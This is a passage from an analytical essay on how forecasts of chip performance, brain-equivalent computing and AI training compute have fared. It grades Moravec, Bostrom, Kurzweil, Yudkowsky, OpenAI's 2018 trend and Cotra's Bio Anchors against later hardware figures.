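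Simpler cores save much more. Fred Pollack, an Intel engineer, compared each new processor design with the previous one in the same manufacturing process. The new design typically took up twice the area but was only about 1.4 times as fast. Gelsinger summarised this as Pollack's rule: a core's performance grows roughly with the square root of its area. If a designer divides a fixed area $A$ into $n$ equal cores, their total performance is proportional to

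$$n\sqrt{\frac{A}{n}} = \sqrt{nA}$$

so sixteen small cores do four times as much work as one large core of the same total area. Each one, however, runs at only a quarter of the large core's speed.

That becomes a problem when part of a program has to run one step at a time. If a job takes one small core one unit of time and a share $s$ of the work is sequential, the sixteen small cores finish it in time $s + (1-s)/16$, and the large core, which is four times as fast as a small one, takes 1/4. The small cores are faster only if $s$ is below 20%. Ordinary desktop programs often had a larger sequential share than that, whereas the scientific programs on large supercomputers had a much smaller one. Gara and colleagues point out that a program can use such machines well only if its sequential share is below a thousandth.

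The Register's *Intel touts Alpha, IBM designs to beat 'hotter than reactor' chips* notes that IBM's POWER4 and Sun's MAJC already had several cores on one chip when Gelsinger recommended the idea in 2001. The ITRS expected the number of cores to double with every technology node. Starting from two at the 130 nm node, that would give 64 in 2016. Intel's largest desktop processor that year had 10 cores and its main server line had up to 24. Designers had used many of the extra transistors for larger cores, more cache memory and built-in graphics, because much of their customers' software couldn't use 64 cores.

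### The forecast for handheld devices

The ITRS made an even bolder forecast of parallel computing for a chip in a handheld organiser.

| Year | Clock speed (MHz) | Billion operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 150 | 0.3 |
| 2004 | 300 | 2 |
| 2007 | 450 | 15 |
| 2010 | 600 | 103 |
| 2013 | 900 | 720 |
| 2016 | 1,200 | 5,042 |

Performance rises almost exactly sevenfold every three years, which suggests that someone chose a growth rate and applied it five times. Clock speed accounts for only a factor of 8 in the total 16,800-fold increase. Most of the rest comes from the number of processor cores, which the ITRS assumed would quadruple with each node, from 4 in 2001 to 4,096 in 2016.

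A leading phone chip of 2016, Qualcomm's Snapdragon 820, could do about 500 billion 32-bit operations a second, almost all of them on its GPU, so the forecast was about ten times too high. Apple's A12 reached the forecast 5 trillion operations a second in September 2018, two years late, in a block of circuits for running neural networks. The Snapdragon's clock ran at about 2.2 GHz, faster than the forecast 1.2 GHz, whereas desktop processors ran slower than forecast.

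The device was supposed to run on 0.1 W throughout, which was hopeless, since phone chips use several watts under load. Kahng's slides show that the roadmap's contributors knew about the gap, because they list a projected peak of 31.4 W for 2016 next to the requirement. That projection implies 160 billion operations per second per watt, which the Snapdragon's GPU would have matched if it drew about 3 W. The projection was therefore a good forecast of efficiency, while the 0.1 W figure was only a target.

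The table also matched the performance figures to uses, with live translation of speech ("real time interpretation") forecast from 2010 at about 100 billion operations a second. Phones had that much computing power by the early 2010s, well before there was software that could translate speech on them, so they generally needed a remote server for most of the decade.

### The graphics processor

In 2001 the ITRS mentioned graphics mainly as one possible job for "helper engines" beside the general-purpose cores, and Gelsinger suggested moving the graphics controller onto the processor chip. *The ITRS MPU and SOC System Drivers*, by Chan, Kahng and colleagues, reports that GPU cores became a separate part of the roadmap's model for phone chips only in the 2013 edition. The same edition dropped a forecast that these chips' processing power would rise a thousandfold between 2011 and 2021.

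A GPU runs the same short program on many pixels at once. In Nvidia's designs, 32 threads (copies of the program working on different data) share each instruction, so the chip needs much less control circuitry per calculation than an ordinary processor. When one group of threads waits for memory, the hardware switches to another. Cyclops used the same method, while Cell left most of this scheduling to the programmer. Graphics also has very little sequential work, and a separate ordinary processor can handle it.

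The GPU's other advantage was its market. People buying GPUs to play video games funded a new design every year or two, long before AI researchers wanted one. Blue Gene had few customers, and Cell depended heavily on one console. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, software that let people write general programs for its GPUs in a version of the C language.

### Where the gains since 2016 came from

Comparing Nvidia's specifications for its leading AI chips of 2016 and 2026 separates the sources of improvement. Except in the first row, the figures are peak rates in trillions of operations a second.

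| | P100 (2016) | Rubin (2026) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 15.3 billion | 336 billion | 22× |
| 64-bit arithmetic | 5.3 | 33 | 6× |
| 32-bit arithmetic, ordinary units | 10.6 | 130 | 12× |
| 16-bit arithmetic | 21 | 4,000 | 190× |
| 4-bit arithmetic, for training | – | 35,000 | – |

Going from 32-bit arithmetic on the P100 to 4-bit arithmetic on Rubin is a gain of about 3,300 times, or 2.25 times a year. It divides into three factors:

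$$12.3 \times 15.4 \times 17.5 \approx 3{,}300$$

- **More transistors (12.3).** This is the growth in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Smaller transistors deserve only part of the credit, because Rubin also has two large pieces of silicon instead of one and uses at least six times as much power.
- **Matrix units (15.4).** These circuits, which Nvidia introduced in 2017, multiply whole blocks of numbers with one instruction. Multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices takes 64 multiplications, so the chip spends far less energy on fetching instructions and moving data for each one. Neural networks consist mostly of matrix multiplication, so they can use these units almost all the time.
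- **Lower precision (17.5).** Halving the number of bits from 32 to 16 doubled the speed on the P100, and going from 16 to 4 adds a factor of 8.75 on Rubin. A multiplier's size grows roughly with the square of the number of significant bits it handles. There are 24 of these in a 32-bit number, 11 in a 16-bit number and 2 in Nvidia's 4-bit format, so the core of the multiplier shrinks from 576 units to 121 and then to 4.

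On a logarithmic scale, each factor accounts for about a third of the gain, though this split is approximate because matrix units also take up transistors. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, gave a similar breakdown in 2023 for a thousandfold gain between 2012 and 2022. He attributed a factor of 16 to number formats, 12.5 to more complex instructions, 2.5 to better manufacturing and 2 to skipping zeros.

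Few programs get the full benefit. Memory bandwidth grew only about 30-fold between the P100 and Rubin, or 240-fold counting numbers delivered rather than bytes, because each number is now an eighth as long. A program has to use each number it loads about 14 times as often as before to keep the arithmetic units busy. Programs that need 64-bit precision gained only a factor of 6, or 20% a year, which helps explain why the TOP500 record has grown so slowly.

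Lower precision can't keep contributing at this rate. Nvidia's chips went from 32 bits to 4 in three halvings, and only two more are possible before reaching a single bit. A forecaster who extends the 2016–2026 trend for another decade assumes that something else will supply the roughly one-third of growth that came from lower precision.

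## How futurists turned hardware curves into dates for AI

From the 1970s on, several futurists forecast when computers would match the human brain. Most estimated how many operations the brain performs per second, extended a curve of computing power per dollar, and found the year when the curve would reach that number. Hans Moravec's and Nick Bostrom's dates for the hardware were mostly about right or too late. Ray Kurzweil's hardware forecast was accurate for 2010 but at least 200 times too high by 2026. Many of their dates for AI itself are still in the future.

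### A worked example

Suppose a fixed sum buys $C$ operations per second in year $t_0$, this number doubles every $T$ years, and the brain performs $B$ operations per second. The computer catches up with the brain in the year

$$t_0 + T\log_2\frac{B}{C}$$

The best-known estimate of $B$ comes from *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998). Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, compared the retina with robot vision programs. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so scaling up by size gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

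According to the same essay, $1,000 bought 1 MIPS in 1990, so matching the brain at that price would take 26.6 more doublings. If computing power per dollar doubled every 12 months, a $1,000 computer would match the brain in about 2017. The date is 2030 if each doubling takes 18 months, and 2043 if it takes 24. Moravec reported all three rates for different periods since the Second World War. The forecast that home computers would match the brain before 2030 implies an average doubling time of about 18 months.

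The estimate of the brain's computing power is at least as uncertain. The essay gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion. Scaling by neurons instead of volume multiplies the retina's figure by only 1,000, so matching the brain would take 10¹² instructions per second. If computing power doubles every 18 months, that moves the date from 2030 to 2020.

Moravec used chess to check the estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS to do the same, or a thirtieth of the estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which would make him about equal to Deep Blue. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a different one would have supported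 a different estimate of the brain's power.

### Moravec's changing dates

Moravec made several such forecasts over 25 years and later described most of them in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004).

| Forecast made | Brain (operations per second) | Machine | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked microprocessors, for a few billion dollars | about 1984 |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | Supercomputer, with funding like a weapons laboratory's | about 2000 |
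| 1988 | 10¹³ | $10 million supercomputer | before 2010 |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | $1,000 personal computer | by 2030 |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 personal computer | before 2030 |

The 1988 dates come from Moravec's book *Mind Children*, in a passage that AI researcher Paul Christiano quotes in a comment under *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021). For both dates, Moravec assumed that the historical rate of improvement would continue. In his 2004 account, he recalls the second prediction slightly differently, as a $10,000 computer by 2020 or 2030.

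The first two dates failed because nobody paid for the machines. Moravec found that computers in general became 100,000 times as powerful between 1960 and 1990, but those available to AI researchers stayed at about 1 MIPS because the researchers' budgets shrank as fast as computing costs. He therefore began predicting when the hardware would be cheap instead of when someone could first build it. His estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain rose tenfold between 1988 and 1998, but the 2030 date did not change because computing costs were falling faster than before.

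The economist Robin Hanson raised two objections, which appear with the 1998 essay. One was that if the typical researcher's computer set the pace of AI, the field could speed up by giving all its machines to a few people and firing everyone else. Moravec replied that taking the equipment from 99% of AI sites would give the rest 100 times the computing power, equal to about seven years of progress, but would probably cost the field 90% of its funding.

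Hanson also pointed out that progress had tracked computing power in areas such as chess and speech recognition, which many AI researchers avoided because they seemed to need so much computing. He added that other areas might depend more on how much knowledge a program had. Moravec answered in 1998 that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs both trillions of operations a second and a huge store of knowledge. This was only an opinion at the time, but it describes today's language models fairly well.

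Moravec assumed that nobody would spend tens of millions of dollars on a machine to do what any person can do. He was wrong, since AI companies now spend billions. But he also suggested that supercomputers might process large sets of training data and that manufacturers could then copy the results into many smaller machines, which is much like what AI companies do today.

### Bostrom's range

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared a range of estimates of the brain's computing power with the speed of the world's fastest supercomputer. His lower estimate was Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations a second. For the upper one, he multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal to get roughly 10¹⁷. The fastest supercomputer at the end of 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. Assuming that speeds doubled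 every 12 or 18 months, Bostrom expected supercomputers to reach the lower estimate between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024.

Bostrom treated software separately from hardware, making a "wild guess" that neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic principles well enough to copy them by about 2012. He also argued that only a few learning rules might be needed, since the human cortex is flexible and looks much the same everywhere. He described backpropagation, a method of training neural networks by passing errors backwards through them, as working well only up to a few thousand neurons, but developers now use it to train almost every large AI model.

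Bostrom's later postscripts handled hardware more carefully than most forecasts of the time. In 2000, four years before clock speeds stalled, Bostrom read about IBM's Blue Gene and wrote that AI forecasters should follow computing power per dollar rather than processor speed, because the two might diverge. In 2008 Bostrom added that the paper made only "the case for" superintelligence by 2033, and that the actual probability was under 50%.

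### Kurzweil's accelerating curve

Kurzweil, an inventor, expected computing power to grow faster and faster. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) forecast that a $1,000 computer would perform a trillion calculations a second in 2009 and match the brain, at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, around 2019. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) gave 2023 as the date for matching the brain.

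*The Singularity Is Near* (2005) lowered the brain estimate to 10¹⁶, for a simulation that reproduces what each brain region does. Simulating every neuron and connection would take about 10¹⁹. The book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, gives a formula for $S$, the calculations per second that $1,000 buys in year $y$:

$$\log_{10} S = 6 \times 3.4^{(y-1900)/100} - 11$$

In Kurzweil's formula, $\log_{10} S$ grows exponentially instead of linearly, as it would in ordinary exponential growth, so the growth rate of $S$ increases from 78% a year in 2000 to 108% in 2020. Kurzweil justified this by arguing that better computers help engineers design the next ones and that spending on computing also grows. Under the formula, $1,000 buys the computing power of one human brain in 2023 and of all human brains combined in 2049.

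Other versions of the forecast differ from the formula. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, which reconstructs the book's argument, finds that the main text puts 10¹⁷ calculations per $1,000 in the early 2030s, while the formula gives 2026. A list of Kurzweil's dates in the German magazine Computerwoche gives 2020 for 10¹⁶. How accurate Kurzweil looks therefore depends on which version a grader chooses.

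Page 61 of the same book has the clock-speed chart that Kurzweil extended to 2016 with ITRS figures. The chart's source note, *Microprocessor Clock Speed*, cites a table in the roadmap's 2002 update for those figures. When the book came out in September 2005, more than a year after Intel cancelled Tejas, the chart still showed clock speeds continuing to rise, and some of those speeds were only targets. Kurzweil's dates for AI didn't depend on this chart, because he fitted the formula to the cost of twentieth-century computers. Correcting the clock speeds would have weakened the book's general argument without changing the 2023 date.

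### What the mailing lists expected

Some people on the Extropians mailing list hoped that new kinds of hardware would bring AI sooner. Eugen Leitl, a regular contributor, was among the most optimistic: in *The race between Nanotechnology and AI*, Leitl (1999) called it "very easy" to build nearly optimal computers from molecular parts and expected people to breed superhuman AI on them by artificial evolution. Others in the discussion assumed that nanotechnology might be possible by 2015. In September 1999, Leitl wrote that AI would be "comparatively easy" if chips moved towards built-in memory, massive parallelism and molecular electronics.

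Cellular designs appealed to the list for similar reasons. *Re: Let's hear Eugene's ideas*, from October 2000, describes "computronium", a three-dimensional block of identical cells, as the best possible computer apart from a quantum one. A year later, in a thread about optical processors that were supposed to perform a trillion operations a second, Leitl preferred about a million small processors with their own memory, much like IBM's original plan for Blue Gene. Moravec had already tried a similar machine, the Connection Machine CM-2, which had 4,096 tiny processors in a grid, but his robot-mapping program never ran faster than about 40 MIPS on it, only twice the speed of his workstation.

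The members disagreed most about molecular electronics. In May 2002 Leitl expected molecular memory by 2012, molecular logic soon after and computronium at least a decade later. Bradbury (2002) replied that the company CALMEC already had molecular memory, but it needed many molecules per bit because lasers had to read and write them. In *Moore's Law hitting the wall in 10 years* (2002), Hal called it "a crazy long shot" that nanotubes, molecular devices or three-dimensional silicon would reach mass production within ten years. Hal was right about nanotubes and molecular devices, and right about three-dimensional silicon by only about a year, since Samsung's stacked flash arrived in 2013.

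Leitl also predicted that hand-coded AI would never matter and that AI was "pure number crunch, though not floating point crunch". The first prediction looks very good today, but the second was wrong because neural networks run mostly on floating-point arithmetic. A post from April 2002 mocked the claim that hardware had become 1,000 times faster since the 1980s, rightly objecting that memory bandwidth hadn't.

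One of the earliest sceptical posts, *Re: The Joys Of Flesh* (1996), warned that a straight line on a logarithmic chart does not show the inventions needed to continue it. The post listed better packaging, massive parallelism, special chips for neural networks and molecular circuits, and said that estimating how long they would take was "somewhat pointless". The first three now supply much of AI's computing power.

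Eliezer Yudkowsky made the boldest forecast in 1999, when he gave 2020 as the most realistic date for an AI to improve itself far beyond human ability. He also predicted a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. The next year he co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In July 1999 Leitl told him that nobody could convert gigabytes and MIPS into neurons without first testing how well a machine solved real problems. That objection applies to every brain estimate in this section.

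### Grading the hardware

The table compares Kurzweil's 2005 formula with an ordinary computer costing about $1,000. The computer for 2000 has an 800 MHz Pentium III. From 2010 on, about half the money goes to a graphics card, and the figures are the manufacturer's stated peak speed for that card. The cards are Nvidia's GTX 480, RTX 3070 and RTX 5070, the last of which launched in March 2025.

| Year | Forecast | Actual, 32-bit | Ratio error | Actual, 4-bit | Ratio error |
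|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 3 × 10⁹ | 0.8 | – | – |
| 2010 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 1.3 × 10¹² | 0.8 | – | – |
| 2020 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 2.0 × 10¹³ | 56 | 3.3 × 10¹⁴ | 3.5 |
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 3.1 × 10¹³ | 3,600 | 4.9 × 10¹⁴ | 220 |

The choice of arithmetic precision changes the last two results by a factor of 16. The right choice is unclear because "calculations per second" in a brain has no exact meaning. Moravec counted instructions on ordinary computers, so 32-bit arithmetic is the fairer comparison for his estimate. Bostrom assumed 5 bits per signal, which is closer to 4-bit arithmetic. Adjusting for inflation since 2005 would reduce the errors for 2026 by less than half.

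The type of chip matters just as much for the 2010 forecast. A $200 four-core processor of that time peaked at about 85 billion operations a second, so the forecast was 13 times too high for a computer without a graphics card. Kurzweil's forecast of a trillion operations a second for 2009 was also right only for a computer with a graphics card.

At either precision, growth slowed when Kurzweil expected it to speed up. The 32-bit speed of a $1,000 computer rose about 400-fold from 2000 to 2010, 15-fold from 2010 to 2020, and only 1.5-fold after that. The first gain was unusually large because it includes the one-time switch from ordinary processors to graphics chips.

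Moravec's and Bostrom's dates for matching the brain did much better.

| Forecast | Operations per second | Machine | Expected | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | $10 million supercomputer | before 2010 | by 2004 |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | $1,000 computer | by 2030 | 2017 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 computer | before 2030 | 2018 in 8-bit, not yet in 32-bit |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | Fastest supercomputer | 2004–2008 | 2005 |
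| Bostrom, 1998 | 10¹⁷ | Fastest supercomputer | 2015–2024 | 2018 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ | $1,000 computer | 2023 | Not yet |

The first row uses a cluster of 1,100 Apple computers at Virginia Tech, which Moravec says cost about $6 million and ran at more than 10¹³ operations a second. Several supercomputers of that speed existed by the early 2000s, though Yudkowsky's essay dates them to 2008. The second row uses AMD's RX Vega 64 graphics card, which launched at $499.

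Whether Moravec's 1998 forecast proves right depends on how one converts instructions into floating-point operations. Grace (2015), of the research project AI Impacts, used a formula based on past computers to convert 100 million MIPS into about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. By that measure, a $1,000 computer reached Moravec's figure in 2025, five years early. If each instruction instead counts as one floating-point operation, 32-bit speed at that price would have to triple by 2030 to meet the forecast, which looks unlikely at the recent pace.

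Another approach is to estimate the cost of renting the hardware. AI Impacts' *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware* estimated in 2015 that Kurzweil's 10¹⁶ operations a second cost about $1,000 an hour. Ten years later, cloud companies rented out Nvidia's H100 for roughly $2 to $3 an hour. Each H100 performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, so ten of them supply 10¹⁶ for $20 to $30 an hour, less than many skilled workers earn. But in the same article, prices based on other estimates of the brain ranged from $3 an hour to $1 trillion an hour.

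### Grading the AI forecasts

The AI forecasts are harder to grade, partly because the terms are vague and partly because several dates are still to come.

| Forecast | Due | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom: enough neuroscience to build AI | about 2012 | Wrong |
| Yudkowsky: war with nanotechnology | before 2015 | Wrong |
| Yudkowsky: self-improving AI far beyond humans | 2020 | Wrong |
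| Kurzweil: simulation of a whole human brain | 2025 | Wrong |
| Kurzweil: a computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | Passed in short tests |
| Bostrom: superintelligence, under 50% likely | 2033 | Not yet due |
| Moravec: humanlike robots possible | before 2050 | Not yet due |

In the Turing test, a computer tries to pass as a person in conversation. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, reported in 2025 that judges in five-minute text chats took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Kurzweil has bet that a computer will pass a stricter version, with two-hour interviews, by the end of 2029. Many AI researchers in 1999 would have considered that date absurdly early, but it now looks reasonable.

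Moravec compared human abilities to a landscape that computers were slowly flooding. Arithmetic lay in the lowlands, chess and proving theorems in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. The flood has now covered the foothills. AI systems prove famous theorems and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They also hold convincing conversations, but robots remain well behind people at most manual work. Moravec was right about how hard physical skills would be but seems to have expected conversation to be equally hard.

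Kurzweil's date for the Turing test has held up much better than his hardware forecast, which suggests that some errors offset each other. Computing power per dollar fell far short of the forecast, but companies spent far more than $1,000. At 2026 prices, about $3.6 million buys the 32-bit computing power that the formula predicted for $1,000, and the largest AI companies spend thousands of times that. Kurzweil also expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, but developers trained neural networks on huge amounts of text, which needed much less neuroscience.

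The brain estimates may also have been wrong. Supercomputers passed Moravec's 10¹⁴ in 2005 and Bostrom's 10¹⁷ in 2018, but human-level AI didn't arrive in either year. Either the brain does more computation than these estimates allow, or the software was missing, or both. So it's too early to say that the errors cancelled out completely. If human-level AI does arrive by 2029, Kurzweil's date will have been right for reasons very different from the ones he gave, and it would be weak evidence that the same method will work again.

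### Why audits of futurists disagree

Kurzweil's supporters often say that 86% of his predictions came true. That figure counts 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", meaning they were off by a year or two. A later independent check of Wikipedia's list of his predictions put his accuracy at 7%.

Much of the gap comes from different lists of predictions and different grading rules. Kurzweil marked his own predictions, gave credit for near misses and could interpret vague wording in his favour. The independent check required a prediction to be true as written. For example, whether the forecast of a trillion calculations a second in 2009 came true depends on whether the grader counts a graphics card. A single accuracy percentage also mixes easy predictions with hard ones. For AI timelines, it's more useful to know that Kurzweil's forecast of computing per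 dollar was good for five years and then increasingly bad.

In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala asked whether experts on AI timelines show any special skill. They took 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and reduced each to a single year. About a third of the experts predicted it was 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed a similar pattern. These similarities are evidence that the experts weren't using better methods, but the accuracy of the other 80 predictions couldn't be judged yet because their dates hadn't come.

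The paper also criticises arguments of the form "Moore's law hence AI", such as Bostrom's. Such an argument works only if AI needs steady effort and no new insights, because nobody can predict when an insight will come. The paper's example of a problem needing insight is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, and it notes that mathematicians rarely try to predict when anyone will solve such a problem.

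Muehlhauser (2016) found that predictions like these were not very independent. Of 65 individual forecasts, 18 came from a close group of futurists who met on mailing lists such as Extropy and SL4 or corresponded with people who did. Another 23 came from one series of interviews. (The four groups in the study add up to 75, so one of the counts is probably a misprint.) The search turned up only three forecasts between 1971 and 1992, two of them Moravec's, and all three extrapolated computing power to the level of the brain. If many forecasters agree because they read the same few calculations, their agreement adds little evidence.

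### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky later rejected this way of dating AI, including his own forecast from 1999. He argues that the date of human-level AI depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power AI needs at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot the first, but they can't measure the second well and know almost nothing about the third, so a good hardware forecast isn't enough to predict the date.

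Yudkowsky illustrates this with energy. The brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and computers obviously use energy in completely different ways. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computing power seems sensible only because we know less about computation than about energy.

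Yudkowsky is also confident that a well-designed AI could use fewer operations than the brain. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so the brain has to do almost everything in parallel, while a chip can perform billions of steps one after another. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but the reverse often isn't possible. If this is right, an accurate brain estimate is more like an upper limit on what the best possible AI would need. The first AI may need more than that, because its designers may be much less efficient than evolution.

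Yudkowsky says Moravec predicted human-level AI for 2010. Christiano and the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out in reply that *Mind Children* gives that date only for when a $10 million computer would have enough power. Kokotajlo found that Moravec expected machines to surpass people in every important way within 50 years of the book, or by about 2038. Yudkowsky also cites Charles Platt's joke rule that forecasters always put AI 30 years away. That fits some of the record, but Moravec gave 2030 as the date for sufficiently powerful $1,000 hardware in both 1988 and 1998, and Kurzweil has not changed his date for the Turing test since 1999.

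Carl Shulman, who studies AI forecasting, replied in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay that computing power for AI had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of researchers had grown by only a few. More computing power also helps researchers find better algorithms, because they can run more experiments. Shulman concluded that forecasters should use computing power, labour and time together but give computing power the most weight. This also counters the comparison with energy, because AI has improved along with computing power and nobody has shown a similar link with energy use. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI safety, objected that a constant number of researchers can still produce steadily better algorithms, so slow growth in labour doesn't make algorithms unimportant.

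Christiano used chess programs to try to separate the contributions of hardware and software. A modern program could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about one-fiftieth of the actual winner's computing power, while modern hardware would have made the old program far more than 1,000 times cheaper to run. Hardware contributed more by this measure, but software contributed more if the goal is to play as well as a program from 2015, because the old programs barely improve when they get that much more power. Better hardware and better software depended on each other, so there is no single answer to how much each contributed.

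Later events partly support both Shulman and Yudkowsky. Computing power did drive much of the progress, as Shulman expected. But Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that the most detailed brain-based forecast, from 2020, was right about the importance of scale and still gave a central date in the 2050s, which now seems implausibly late. Yudkowsky expected such dates to be unreliable, and his own earlier brain-based forecast, for 2020, was too early.

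## How forecasts of AI training compute have fared since 2018

Since 2018, most forecasts linking hardware to AI have concerned training compute, the number of operations needed to train a model, rather than the speed of a single computer. The best-known forecast, from 2020, came close on chip prices and spending but was too low on algorithmic efficiency, with projected gains of about 30% a year compared with a measured rate of about 200%. Forecasts that extended the growth in training compute were far too high.

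### The compute identity

If a company rents its chips, a model's training compute is the money spent on the run multiplied by the operations each dollar buys. In an interactive forecast by Epoch AI, these two factors, investment and price-performance, give what it calls "physical FLOP". If the company buys the chips, the length of the run matters too:

$$C = S \times p \times u \times t$$

Here $S$ is the money spent on chips for the run, $p$ is the peak FLOP/s that a dollar buys, $u$ is the share of that peak the run achieves, and $t$ is its length in seconds. For example, 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips cost roughly $900 million and have a combined peak of about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Running at 40% of peak for 100 days, they perform about 10²⁶ operations.

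Effective compute adds algorithmic progress. If a new training method reaches the same ability with a third of the operations, Epoch AI calls that a compute efficiency gain of three and multiplies it by the training compute:

$$E = C \times A$$

The old roadmaps covered only part of one factor, $p$. The ITRS forecast how small, fast and cheap transistors would become, but not how many operations a dollar would buy. Kurzweil and Moravec forecast $p$ directly, and Moravec's early dates also assumed a level of spending. None of these forecasts included a separate growth rate for run length or algorithmic progress.

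### The trend that OpenAI measured in 2018

*AI and Compute*, published in May 2018 by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI, found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5-fold a year. It had risen 300,000-fold between AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep learning boom, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from October 2017. Amodei and Hernandez presented this as a measurement, not a forecast, but warned against being confident that the trend would stop soon.

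The table extends their trend from AlphaGo Zero, which took about 1.6 × 10²³ operations to train. OpenAI published the figure for GPT-3, but the figures for GPT-4 and xAI's Grok 4 are outside estimates.

| Model | Released | 2018 trend | Actual or estimated | Ratio error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²³ | about 300 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 9 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10²⁵ | about 4,500 |
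| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 3 × 10³¹ | 5 × 10²⁶ | about 55,000 |

The trend had already ended when OpenAI published it. GPT-3, which came two and a half years after AlphaGo Zero, used only about twice as much compute. Much of the earlier growth came from researchers moving from a few GPUs to hundreds or thousands, which they could afford only because the first runs had been so cheap. Clock speeds had a similar temporary boost in the 1990s, which Intel also extrapolated.

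Ryan Carey, writing for AI Impacts in 2018, argued that spending limits would end the trend within about three and a half to ten years. In 2022, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University calculated that a training run on the old trend would soon cost more than annual US GDP. All three were right that the pace was unaffordable. But training compute kept growing more slowly, by about fourfold a year between GPT-3 and Grok 4, and that was enough for rapid progress in AI.

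### Bio Anchors, step by step

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, usually called Bio Anchors, was the most influential AI timeline of the early 2020s. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) treats it as a later version of the method that Moravec and Kurzweil pioneered. Cotra estimated how many operations it would take to train a model as capable as a brain, whereas Moravec and Kurzweil had matched computers to the brain's speed.

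Cotra first estimated the brain's computing power. Her central estimate was 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and she guessed that a comparable AI model would need about ten times as much to run.

The second step was the amount of training. Cotra didn't know which comparison was right, so she used several and gave each a weight.

| Anchor | What training would take | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | As many operations as a brain performs while growing up | 5% |
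| Short horizon | Many examples, each lasting seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Medium horizon | Many examples of intermediate length | 30% |
| Long horizon | Many examples, each lasting up to years | 15% |
| Genome | A model with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | All the operations in all animal brains since they first evolved | 10% |
| None of these | More than any of the anchors allows | 10% |

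The lifetime anchor is about 10²⁴ FLOP, only a few times the compute used to train GPT-3. It assumes a brain performing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for thirty years, or about 10⁹ seconds. The evolution anchor is more than 10⁴⁰ FLOP. The three horizon anchors depend on how long a model must act before anyone can tell whether it acted well. Learning from one-day tasks takes 86,400 times as much compute as learning from the same number of one-second tasks.

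The third step was to project how much compute developers could afford. Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years and that the largest training run would cost $1 billion by 2025. After that, spending would double every two years until it reached 1% of US GDP. Better algorithms would also reduce the compute needed for a given result. The model then calculated, for each year, the probability that developers could afford more compute than was required. That probability reached 50% around 2050.

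Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, finds that the strange-looking anchors barely affect the forecast. The highest and lowest roughly cancel, and keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days, gives nearly the same result. AI systems now often finish day-long software tasks but haven't reached human level generally, so the short-horizon anchor looks too low.

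The algorithm estimate mattered much more, and Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on it than on any other main component. Her chief source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Tom Brown, who took image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019 and trained each until it matched AlexNet's accuracy. The most efficient one needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, so the compute required had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 1.7-fold a year.

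Cotra then lowered this rate to about 1.3. She argued that researchers could work directly on a narrow benchmark, but could not yet train a transformative model and measure the improvement. Such a model might also need progress on several separate problems, such as vision, language and movement. These reasons were sensible, but the adjustment moved the estimate further from the later measurement of 3. On a logarithmic scale, it accounts for about a third of the gap between 1.3 and 3, and the rest arose because the source's rate was already too low.

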